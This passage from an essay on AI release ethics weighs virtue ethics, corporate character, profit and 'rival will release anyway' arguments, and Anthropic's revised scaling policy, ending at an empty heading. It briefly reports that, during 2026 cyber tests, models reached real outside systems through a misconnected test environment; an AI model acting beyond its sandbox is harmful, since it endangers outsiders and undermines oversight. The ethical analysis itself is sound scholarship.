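In *AI virtues*, Hagendorff (2020) tries to identify the virtues that people who build AI need. He took the principles that recur in published AI ethics guidelines, such as fairness, transparency and safety, and asked what kind of person would tend to meet the demands of each. He arrived at four basic virtues: justice, honesty, responsibility and care. Two more, prudence and fortitude, help people act on those four. The last column of the table below applies the virtues to the company with the leaky filter.

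| Virtue | What Hagendorff means by it | What it might lead someone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Acting without prejudice or favouritism | Take harm to strangers as seriously as harm to customers |
| Honesty | Being open about mistakes and shortcomings | Report 13 failures, not "around 10" |
| Responsibility | Feeling answerable for results even when many people share the work | Refuse to assume that another team will catch the problem |
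| Care | Sensing other people's needs and wanting to meet them | Ask what each of the 13 attacks could do to somebody |
| Prudence | Knowing one's own biases | Wonder whether 13 looks small because of the launch date |
| Fortitude | Keeping to one's convictions under pressure | Say all this in front of the chief executive |

Hagendorff intends prudence to counter weaknesses in people's thinking. People favour their own group and overrate both their own ethics and their organisation's. They also switch off their moral concerns through a set of habits psychologists call moral disengagement. For example, they might call the 13 failures "edge cases", point out that a rival's filter is worse, or leave the matter to a committee.

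Fortitude helps people withstand outside pressures, including money, tiredness, deadlines, colleagues and bosses. Hagendorff gives the example of a manager who wants a risky product on the market as fast as possible and an employee who insists on piloting it first. Money can also make an ethical decision look like a plain business decision, an effect related to what psychologists call ethical fading. Punishments can do the same. If a company fined teams for exceeding the limit on attacks, a team might compare the fine with the value of launching on time, which would restart the weighing that the rule was meant to prevent.

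Hagendorff supports his case against relying on principles with research in which a professional code of ethics had no significant effect on software developers' decisions. His case for virtues is more speculative. He assumes that a just person will "automatically" be motivated to build fair systems, but a well-meaning engineer can build an unfair system without realising it.

Vallor, in *Technology and the Virtues*, argues that a good future will take better people as well as better technology. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists her twelve "technomoral" virtues, which include honesty, courage, humility, care and self-control. She uses "self-control" more broadly than Aristotle did, to cover both restraining wrong desires and cultivating right ones. On her account, a director who has to resist the urge to launch may, with practice, come to want something better. Vallor counts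 moral habituation among the ways people improve themselves. A company might start small, by delaying a minor feature for a week because one test is unfinished, so that its managers are used to waiting by the time a delay could lose them a major customer.

Another of Vallor's elements of moral self-cultivation is the appropriate extension of moral concern. This applies directly to the company that left half the possible loss out of its calculation because strangers would bear that half.

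*Virtues Not Principles* (2020), from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, recommends temperance to people who work on AI because a desire for recognition or power, or even pure intellectual curiosity, can cloud their judgement. A researcher with no shares in the company may still need restraint, because they may badly want to see how people use a new model.

### Can a company have a character?

Boards and executives change, and no one makes a release decision alone. If individuals have characters but companies don't, outsiders can't learn much about a company's future conduct from the virtues of the people now running it.

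Geoff Moore thinks companies can be called virtuous, self-controlled, weak-willed or vicious, at least as a metaphor. One of his cases concerns airline pilots who for many years dumped surplus fuel before landing. The pilots don't seem to have been bad people. Carrying extra fuel was prudent and landing light was safer, so nobody thought about the environment until one pilot protested. Moore asks why the airlines had let the practice become normal and waited for a pilot to question it. Something was wrong with how the airlines made decisions, even though it is hard to identify any one person who acted badly.

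He borrows MacIntyre's term "compartmentalisation" for part of the problem. The norms of a job determine which considerations count at work and which people leave at home. MacIntyre's example is power company executives who couldn't consider getting people to use less electricity, though as parents and citizens they might have favoured it. Here too, reasons are excluded, but this time the exclusion works against the public.

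Moore thinks a strong company culture is no substitute for good character, because companies often build their cultures around success. He cites Citicorp, whose declared values included being the biggest and most profitable. An AI company where everybody passionately believes in getting to powerful AI first has a strong culture, but that culture may make it harder for anyone to suggest waiting.

Philosophers still disagree about whether a company can be a moral agent. Moore's *Corporate character, corporate virtues* reports John Hasnas's view that it can't, but that talking as if it could helps people to condemn what its employees do and the culture they work in. For release decisions, it may be enough to ask whether the company would still wait for the filter if its whole board were replaced over the next five years. If it would, because of whom it promotes, how it runs its meetings and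 what its staff expect of one another, then it has something that functions much like a character. In a company like that, a sales forecast would seem irrelevant to the filter review, which is about as near to silencing as an organisation can get.

Moore's list of corporate virtues includes two that fit AI companies particularly well. Integrity means showing the same virtues in all of a company's activities. A company lacks it if it tests its public models carefully but lets its own staff run an untested one on sensitive work. Constancy means pursuing the same goods over time, even as circumstances and people change. A company can revise its safety limits and still have constancy if it has learned something about the danger, but it looks much less constant if it loosens a limit the week after a model fails.

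### Do situations matter more than character?

Around 2000 the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris argued that most people don't have virtues of the traditional kind, because small changes in their situation affect their behaviour too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes the experiments they relied on. In one, people heard a crash and a woman's scream from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who took no notice. In one of Stanley Milgram's experiments, 65% of people obeyed orders to give another person electric shocks, up to a level they thought was lethal. If people's situations affect them this much, an AI company might do better to move its launch date than to look for courageous directors.

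Some of the evidence has held up badly. In one study, 88% of people who had just found a coin in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, against 4% of those who hadn't, but other researchers have had trouble replicating it. Hagendorff cites that study too, along with a simulated prison experiment that critics want removed from psychology textbooks. Real emergencies also differ from laboratory ones. In 219 recordings of aggression in public places in three countries, at least one bystander intervened 91% of the time. On average, though, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than 4 intervened.

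Many defenders of Aristotle reply that he always thought virtue was rare. That reply protects the theory, but it does little to help a company that has to fill a dozen senior jobs.

Doris accepted that people have "local" traits, which are stable in narrow circumstances. A tester may be completely reliable about recording results and still keep quiet when the chief executive dismisses them. A company could therefore give people jobs that suit the traits they have, and make someone else responsible for raising objections. Milgram's work suggests that this should be someone with authority, because people stopped giving shocks almost at once when two authority figures gave contradictory orders. A safety lead with enough standing to contradict the chief executive openly may make it much easier for everyone else in the room to vote for a delay.

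The experiments therefore cast more doubt on Hagendorff's hopes for individual fortitude than on his other advice, which includes reducing time pressure and having managers set an example. Character still matters, because someone has to choose to give the safety lead that standing. The best time to do so is before the launch date is set, when it takes much less courage.

### What outsiders can see

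Customers and regulators can't see a director's motives. The virtuous director and the self-controlled one cast the same vote, and a vicious director might too if a delay happened to be profitable. A company also has good commercial reasons to seem virtuous. Hagendorff describes companies that fill their reports with ethical language while engaging in misconduct or fraud, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute warns of review boards with no power over decisions.

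Moore answers that one judges a company's character by watching it for a long time. Outsiders could look at what it did when honesty was against its interests, such as whether it reported a failed test that nobody else would have found, or waited when no law required it to. This evidence is useful, but an AI company may have only a few years of relevant history, in which its models, its leaders and the money at stake have all changed a great deal. Good conduct when a delay cost $10 million doesn't prove that the company will behave well when a delay costs $10 billion. And if a release could do very serious harm, it is dangerous to judge the company by waiting to see how it behaves.

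Supporters of virtue largely concede this. Hagendorff wants third-party audits for cases where virtue fails, and Moore accepts that complex organisations may also need formal checks and balances.

### A sincere leader can be wrong

Dow Corning, which made silicone breast implants, had codes of conduct, ethics seminars for its employees worldwide and an excellent reputation. When people began to link the implants to disease, its managers defended the product and appealed to science. But when the US regulator banned the implants in 1992, nobody had systematically studied their effects. Later research found no significant causal link with connective tissue disease, the main illness in question, but the company had lacked the evidence to justify its confidence. Moore partly blames the company's pursuit of sales. He also agrees with the ethicist Daryl Koehn that the company had not heard women's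 views, because it had promoted no women into positions of authority.

The leader of an AI company could make a similar mistake while caring deeply about strangers. In the earlier sum, with everyone's losses counted, a 95% chance of avoiding harm meant the company should wait. A leader who puts the chance at 99% gets 9.9 − 3, or +6.9, and releases. The sum favors release above about 96.8%, and equally honest people's estimates could easily fall on either side of that figure.

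McDowell could reply that virtue is a kind of knowledge, so a leader who misjudges the risk isn't fully virtuous, however sincere. That keeps the theory intact but makes virtuous leaders harder to identify. It is also unclear how anyone would acquire such knowledge about rare disasters. People learn to be kind partly by seeing, many times a day, how others react to what they do, but nobody gets that much practice at judging whether a model will cause a catastrophe.

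Humility and prudence help a leader avoid errors that come from pride or from wanting to launch, and can prompt the leader to look for missing facts. Before the meeting about the filter, the leader could ask the most worried person on the safety team for an estimate of the risk, and write down which test result would be bad enough to stop the launch.

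## Commercial gain and convenience as reasons to release

An executive who wants to launch the model with the leaky filter now can give several commercial reasons. Customers would benefit from the model. The revenue would pay for safety research. A successful company can influence its rivals and lawmakers. And the company owes its shareholders a return. Executives often combine these claims, as in "we have to succeed commercially to do any good", but any one of them can be true when the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

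### What each claim would have to show

Sales are some evidence that a model benefits its users, since businesses seldom keep paying for software that doesn't help them. But customers already have the old model, so the executive has to show what they gain by getting the new one now instead of in six weeks. Getting a somewhat better coding assistant six weeks sooner is worth much less than having one at all. Sales are also weak evidence about effects that users don't notice. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic told investors that nobody yet fully understands what regular use of its product could do to "mental health, cognitive development, and social behavior".

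Revenue pays for safety research over many years, but it is much harder to show that this research would shrink if one launch slipped. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus. If its safety research cost $2 billion a year (an invented figure), that money would last more than 60 years. The company could reply that it has promised chip and server suppliers more than three times its cash and investments, and that investors only provided the cash because they expected revenue. These are fair points about why it needs customers in general, but they don't show that it needs the ones it would gain by launching this month.

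The claim about influence needs evidence that a rival changed its conduct because of what the successful company did, or that a law came out stronger because the company argued for it. In October 2026 Politico reported on a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to the sceptical blog Tech Trenches, the bill would have let the government halt a model only by going to court over an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. Anthropic soon promised to revise that wording, and in November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that federal law should leave states free to go further. Influence over lawmakers helps safety only if the company uses it to get stricter rules than it would otherwise face.

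A company's duty to its shareholders depends largely on what it promised them. Before selling shares, Anthropic stated on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Buyers could have read this before they invested. Public shareholders can vote, but the founders can outvote them on ordinary matters, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that they will have "zero voice" in running the company. Directors should arguably take extra care of people who can't protect their own money. But the strangers whom a model might harm have even less say, and they never chose to take a stake in the company.

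### Profit when strangers bear the harm

The economist Milton Friedman argued in a 1970 essay that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits. Executives work for the owners, so an executive who spends company money on a social cause is spending other people's money. Friedman thought this amounted to levying a tax and deciding how to use it, which is a job for elected governments. One of his examples was a company that cuts pollution by more than the law requires and more than its interests justify. American law gave him some support. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* cites David Ciepley's history of court decisions that treated corporations as their stockholders' property and executives as the stockholders' agents.

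Friedman expected companies to obey the law, respect ethical custom and compete without deception or fraud. But if no law limits how many attacks a misuse filter may let through, then under Friedman's argument the company may launch unless custom forbids it, even when strangers would suffer the harm. Legislators are left to write a better rule. This works tolerably well for a familiar danger like factory smoke, but badly for one that only the developer has measured, because legislators may not hear of it until after the release. A company that lobbies over the rules also helps write them, so it can't claim that it merely follows them.

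The executive's argument might fail even on Friedman's terms. Friedman thought executives should do what the owners want, which would generally be to make money, but he allowed that people might set up a corporation for another purpose, such as running a hospital. People who bought shares in a public benefit corporation arguably agreed to less profit for the sake of its purpose, so a director who waits for the filter isn't taxing them without their consent.

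Stakeholder theory holds that managers should run a company for more people than its shareholders. R. Edward Freeman, who popularised the idea in *Strategic Management* (1984), defined a stakeholder as anyone who can affect the company's success or whom the company affects in pursuing it. By that definition, a stranger whom an attacker could hurt with the model's help is a stakeholder. Some narrower definitions include only the groups a company needs to survive, which excludes the stranger.

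Even the broad definition does little to help directors decide. The waiting customers, the sales staff and the shareholders are all stakeholders who would like the model released now, so an executive who wanted to launch could truthfully report that most stakeholder groups were in favour. The economist Michael Jensen objected that managers with many goals and no way to trade them off cannot, in practice, be held to any of them.

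In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), the philosopher Joseph Heath argues that the reason for letting companies seek profit is that competition normally pushes them to make what people want without waste, so profit-seeking serves other people even when nobody intends it to. This requires that buyers know what they are getting, that no seller can control the market, and that prices cover all the costs, including costs to people outside the sale. Economists call it a market failure when one of these conditions isn't met, and Heath thinks companies shouldn't profit from such failures even if the law lets them. He compares business to competitive sport, in which players may try hard to beat each other but not in ways that defeat the purpose of the game.

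Harm to strangers is a standard kind of market failure. In the earlier table, immediate release to everyone earned 50 and caused 70 in expected harm. A company that had to pay for that harm would lose 20, so the release is profitable only because other people bear the harm. Release to ten customers earned 15 and caused 10 in expected harm, so the company could pay for the harm and still keep 5. Heath's view also explains why a rival's losses are different. A rival suffers when its customers leave for a better model, but competition is supposed to work that way.

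Asking whether the company could afford to pay for the harm is a rough test, because it leaves out benefits that nobody pays for. Waiting six weeks would fail the test, bringing in only 5 against harm of 30, even though the public would be slightly better off overall. It is also impossible to price a rare catastrophe reliably. Still, Heath gives the clearest account of when revenue is a good reason to release a model. If informed customers want it and the company has kept the risk to everyone else low, wanting their money is a respectable reason to sell it.

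### What Anthropic told its investors

Companies usually present their safety measures to the public as evidence of responsibility, but a company that sells shares also has to tell investors how those measures might hurt its business. In its October 2026 prospectus, as quoted by Yeni Şafak, Anthropic acknowledged that such measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't adopt similar limits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) also reports warnings that the measures may affect revenue growth, and that the directors' duties to people other than shareholders may conflict with financial performance and affect the value of the shares. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, pauses in training, such as the one the company had just taken, could delay revenue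 and leave it behind its rivals.

Anthropic also told investors that too little safety could cost them money, because it might have to withdraw or retrain a model after release "at significant expense". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes another warning that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. So even a company that cared only about money would have some reason to make its own models safe and to want its rivals' models to be safe.

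That reason covers only the harm that comes back to the company through lawsuits, lost customers or new laws. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote at great length about those risks and said little about the risks to everyone else. He wants AI companies to produce a second prospectus, for the public. The law requires a prospectus to tell buyers how they might lose money, which partly explains the imbalance. Anyone using one to judge a release would also have to count the harm that costs the company nothing.

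The warnings are weak evidence of how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. Companies about to list their shares routinely disclose everything that might go wrong, and the phrase "could slow" doesn't commit Anthropic to anything. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic understated both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it. A company selling shares has an obvious motive to do so, whereas its chief executive has a motive to overstate both when he writes for the public.

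### The race to the top

Amodei has made the fullest case that one company's commercial success can make other companies safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had tried to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed, so that AI companies would compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how the race is supposed to work. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and some of the people it wants to hire join for that reason. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. He compares the process to Adam Smith's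 invisible hand because no one needs to direct it.

This seems plausible for practices that job candidates can see. A researcher comparing two offers knows whether each company publishes its safety research, but probably doesn't know how many attacks each company's filter lets through. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* reports that the philosopher John Corvino raised a similar problem for the older idea that morality pays. The idea fails when people most need business ethics, because that is when doing the right thing costs money.

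In a response to Amodei's essay, Mowshowitz adds that job candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of how much the practice matters in recruiting. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway. He also welcomes one apparent success. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of its employees, and OpenAI then made a similar commitment. But a White House accord also called for such steps, so OpenAI may have had other reasons. A rival copying an expensive practice that no government had asked for would be much better evidence.

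Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. The clearest case is Claude Mythos. Tech Trenches quotes a post in which he wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model back from February to June 2026. If so, that was a real sacrifice, and it is better evidence of the company's priorities than a policy document could be. However, only Anthropic knows how large its lead was and what it would have earned.

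Other releases went ahead quickly. A week after Amodei's September essay, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was thinking of launching a model to counter OpenAI's momentum. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 three days later, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading. None of this proves that Amodei was insincere, since a company can want the industry to slow down and still ship models it considers safe. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei wrote about slowing it.

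Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic, by racing to build more powerful AI, pushes its rivals to race as well. He thinks that even the best safety practices in the industry are still badly inadequate. Amodei concedes much of this. He writes that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also accelerates the field, and that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead.

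Some invented figures show what the two of them disagree about. Suppose the industry would release 10 powerful models a year without Anthropic, each with a 1% chance of causing a serious accident. That makes 0.1 expected accidents a year. If Anthropic's example cuts the risk of each model to 0.7%, but the competition it adds raises the number of models to 15, the expected number of accidents is 0.105. The industry has become more careful and the public is slightly worse off. In general, the strategy reduces accidents only if

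speed-up × share of risk remaining < 1.

A 30% cut in each model's risk is therefore worthwhile only if it comes with a speed-up of less than about 43%. Nobody has good estimates of either number. The calculation also favors the strategy, because it assumes that a faster pace doesn't make each model more dangerous. Amodei himself now argues that safety work needs more time to catch up.

Under this theory, a company has to stay commercially strong to keep its influence, but it doesn't always have to be in first place. If it can still drive a race to the top from second place, then avoiding a six-week delay that would put it there is a weaker reason to launch than it sounds.

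### Convenience

Convenience for a model's users has a quite different moral standing from convenience for its developer. If a new model lets a nurse dictate notes instead of typing them, the time saved counts among the benefits of release. If the developer keeps its launch date or skips a slow test, it gains a business saving, like renting a cheaper office, but strangers may bear the extra risk.

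Convenience can justify a choice between options that are equally good for everyone else. If two tests detect the same problems, the company should run the quicker one. Convenience can also justify dropping a test whose result could not change the release decision. Most companies could probably find a few such tests, and testers' time is limited.

Beyond that, a test's value depends on what it might prevent. In the earlier example, a 2% chance of losing 300 gives an expected loss of 6. A test with no false alarms would be worth 6 if it caught every harmful model, and 3 if it caught half of them. If either test costs 1 in staff time and delay, the company should run it. The American judge Learned Hand used much the same reasoning in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. He thought an owner was negligent for failing to take a precaution that would have cost less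 than the loss multiplied by its probability.

Hand's formula weighs the owner's trouble against other people's losses, so an owner can skip any precaution that is troublesome enough. That seems right when a company chooses its tests, because a company that ran every imaginable test would never release anything. But it seems wrong in the week before a launch, when the people judging whether a rerun is worthwhile are tired and would have to do it themselves. The company can consider convenience when it designs the testing schedule, then disregard it when someone proposes to cut the schedule short.

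A promised release date is a harder case because other people may have relied on it. A hospital that has trained its staff for a Monday launch has a better complaint than a customer who is just impatient. The company therefore has a reason to help the hospital, perhaps by paying for the wasted training or extending its use of the old model, but this does little to justify releasing an unfinished model to everyone else.

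Companies sometimes have better reasons than convenience for dropping a test. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, an error left Anthropic's testing environment connected to the internet, and four of the company's models reached real outside systems. NDTV reports that Anthropic then suspended some of its cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models. The tests had put outsiders at risk, which was a good reason to stop them. But whatever its reason, a company that stops a test knows less about its next model, and should be slower to release that model until it has a safe replacement for the test.

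### Does the money serve safety?

When companies defend a release by saying the revenue will pay for safety, that revenue should be judged by the good it does. In the earlier table, releasing to everyone now earned 45 more than waiting six weeks and left the public 35 worse off. If the company spent 5% of the extra revenue, or 2.25 units, on safety research, each unit would have to do almost 16 units of good to offset the public's loss. If it spent all 45, each unit would have to do only about 0.8. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much of the money goes to safety and how well the research works, and executives who make it rarely give either figure.

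If revenue does serve safety, certain things should happen as a company grows, and outsiders can look for results that would count against it.

| What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Safety work grows along with sales | Sales double while the share of staff and computing power devoted to safety falls |
| The company sometimes gives up sales | It delays only when the delay costs it little |
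| Rivals copy its good practices | They copy its pace of release but not its tests |
| Its influence leads to stronger laws | In private it asks lawmakers for less than it supports in public |

Some recent evidence favours Anthropic. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so it moved around 2% of its staff, though these people were probably harder to replace than most. The number of people moved also doesn't show how much safer the models became. Outsiders would need to see whether the safety teams kept their computing power and those people the next time a rival pulled ahead.

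Mowshowitz, however, reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, because Anthropic believes it will otherwise lose to its rivals. If that reading is right, much of the revenue will pay for faster AI progress, which will give the safety research it also funds more to catch up with. That research could fall further behind even if the company doubled its spending on it.

The argument also needs a point at which the company would have enough revenue. If $5 billion was necessary for influence and $50 billion is still not sufficient, "we need to succeed in order to do good" will support every launch the company wants to make. The company could guard against this by writing down in advance what would persuade it that the strategy had failed. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei hasn't explained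 why he expects the company to notice if that were true, or to stop if it did.

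## The argument that a rival will release anyway

The executive who wants to launch the model with the leaky filter has another argument, and at first it seems to have nothing to do with money. A rival will ship a comparable model next month. Six more weeks of work on the filter would then protect almost nobody, because anyone the filter stopped could use the rival's model instead. In steps, the argument is:

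1. A rival's model already poses the risk, or soon will, and its protections are weaker than ours.
2. People whom our protections stop will use the rival's model.
3. So our restraint prevents little harm.
4. Our restraint costs us a lot.
5. So we may lower our protections or release sooner.

The argument is about marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline. Here the baseline is a world in which the rival has already released its model. In the earlier table, immediate release to everyone brought a public benefit of 40 and an expected harm of 70. If 90% of that harm would happen anyway through the rival's model, releasing the company's model adds only 7 units of harm, which looks acceptable against a benefit of 40.

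But the rival's model would also provide much of the benefit. If it provided 90% of that too, the company would add 4 units of benefit and 7 of harm, and the public would still be worse off. In general, if the rival replaces a share r of both, the public's gain from the release is

(1 − r) × (40 − 70),

which is negative for every r below 1. The rival's launch makes the decision matter less to the public but doesn't reverse it. What reverses it is the company's revenue of 50, if the rival's launch leaves most of that intact. The argument was about money after all.

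To avoid this, the executive has to show that the rival replaces a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. It might, because attackers look for the weakest filter while ordinary customers look for the model that suits their work. If the rival replaced 90% of the harm and half of the benefit, the release would add 20 in benefit and 7 in harm, for a net public value of +13. But the executive would need evidence for both percentages, and the rival's launch date doesn't provide it.

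### Glover on making no difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In one of his examples, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did such work, but says that someone else would otherwise take the job. In another, a government defends selling arms to an oppressive regime by arguing that a different country would sell them otherwise.

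Glover thought the consequences of an act matter a great deal, so he accepted that the excuse has some force if the outcome really would be the same. But he thought people claim it would be the same too easily, because they forget the side effects. Someone who takes the job makes it a little more respectable, which may influence colleagues, who influence others in turn. He called such effects spirals. An AI company that releases a model with a weak filter may similarly give its rivals a reason to stop improving their own filters.

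Glover also discussed a different excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred villagers each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a difference that any villager could notice, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that we should count each bandit as causing a fraction of the harm, even if nobody could feel that fraction alone. He made an exception for cases with a real threshold, such as an election, where one more vote for a candidate who loses by thousands changes nothing.

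AI companies use both excuses, often in the same sentence. They say that attackers will use the rival's model instead (replacement) and that their own release would add only a little risk (size). The objection about the beans applies to the second excuse.

Some people would refuse the weapons job whatever anyone else did. Glover connected this attitude with Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover was wary of it, since people can avoid doing wrong themselves without helping any victim. Bernard Williams had made the problem harder with a similar example, in which the chemist who would take the job instead is keener and would work faster. The first chemist might make things worse by refusing. Anthropic has made much the same argument about AI, that things might get worse if careful companies stop while careless ones continue.

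### What the company frameworks allowed

In October 2025, several companies' safety frameworks included a version of the executive's argument. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the London nonprofit GovAI, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to other developers' models.

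| Company and version | What it compared its model with | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer's highly capable model without comparable safeguards | Lower safeguards, under several conditions |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A developer that had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower safeguards, while urging the US government to act |
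| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models of similar ability with weaker security | Lower security for the model's weights |
| Meta, February 2025 | A world without "this particular model" | The model counts as critical only if the threat scenario wouldn't happen without it |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Current tools, including open-weight models | A lower estimate of the danger the model adds |
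| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | A lower estimate of the danger the model adds |

OpenAI's clause was the most demanding. The company had to confirm rigorously that the other developer had released or built such a model, and judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

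Anthropic's clause had no such requirement to stay ahead of the other developer. It applied even if a rival was only "on track to imminently pass" a threshold, so the company could have acted on a forecast. Its original 2023 policy was much narrower. It reserved the exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading recklessly towards global catastrophe, and Anthropic would have used it only in consultation with governments.

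In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept the more modest claim that some protections benefit society much less unless the whole industry applies them.

Comparing risks is normal in other industries. European transport regulators use the principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. But Williams and colleagues point out that no aviation company could expect a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. Whether a comparison is reasonable depends on the baseline. A company can compare its model with what a person could do unaided, with the tools of some past year, with its own last model or with a rival's latest one. A baseline set by a rival's latest model changes whenever the rival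 releases a new one, unlike a fixed baseline such as the tools available in 2021.

Suppose each new model is allowed to add 5% to the existing risk because 5% isn't a "meaningful" increase. After ten such increases, the risk is about 63% higher than at the start (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), though no single increase counted as meaningful. The brief calls this a "boiling frog" problem.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer doesn't solve the problem either. If five companies' filters each let through 10 of 1,000 test attacks and a sixth company's lets through 40, all five could relax to 39 and still truthfully claim to be safer than the sixth. The industry average would rise from 15 to about 39.

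### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its policy on 24 February 2026. It had presented the old policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without protections that kept the risk acceptable, subject to the exception above. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic won't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if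 competitors are blazing ahead".

The version of July 2026 has three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
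| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary |
| One competitor has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" roughly means a model that could replace or dramatically speed up whole teams of top researchers in a field such as AI itself. Even for such a model, none of the three commitments in the table requires a delay if one careless rival is level with Anthropic. A company would also feel the most pressure to release in that situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

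Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start from strong protections and could lower them if competitors didn't follow. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. It didn't lower any protection already in place. It also now requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a risk report if the decision to go ahead relies partly on marginal risk.

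Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave his own reasons the same day in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He writes that he never thought it good for responsible companies to slow down alone. The old policy implied that Anthropic would soon have to protect its models' weights from state-backed thieves, and he saw no plausible way to do that in time without something like a pause, perhaps lasting years. He also thought the old rules pressured staff to judge models safe.

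Karnofsky's most interesting reason concerns what he calls a "grey zone". In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections against its models helping with biological and chemical weapons because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after much further work, including a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time in this position. He thinks a company that paused there would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm, and governments wouldn't respond.

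This is a serious objection to automatic pauses, but it also weakens the case for following a rival. A company in the grey zone can't determine how dangerous its own model is, even with full access to it. It is much less able to show that a competitor's model already poses the same danger, which is the first step of the executive's argument.

Karnofsky's critics objected less to his reasoning than to what Anthropic had led people to believe. In the LessWrong discussion of his post, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression, but notes that he and others had written about escape clauses from the beginning. If people did rely on the promise, they have the kind of complaint that Colin's wife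 would have, and an escape clause in a footnote only partly answers it.

Williams and Freund came to view Anthropic's rewritten policy more favourably than they had at first. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company won't keep, though they worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also argue that if Anthropic believes no company can act alone, it should be pushing harder for regulation that binds them all. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, similarly concludes that the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic.

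### OpenAI slows down first

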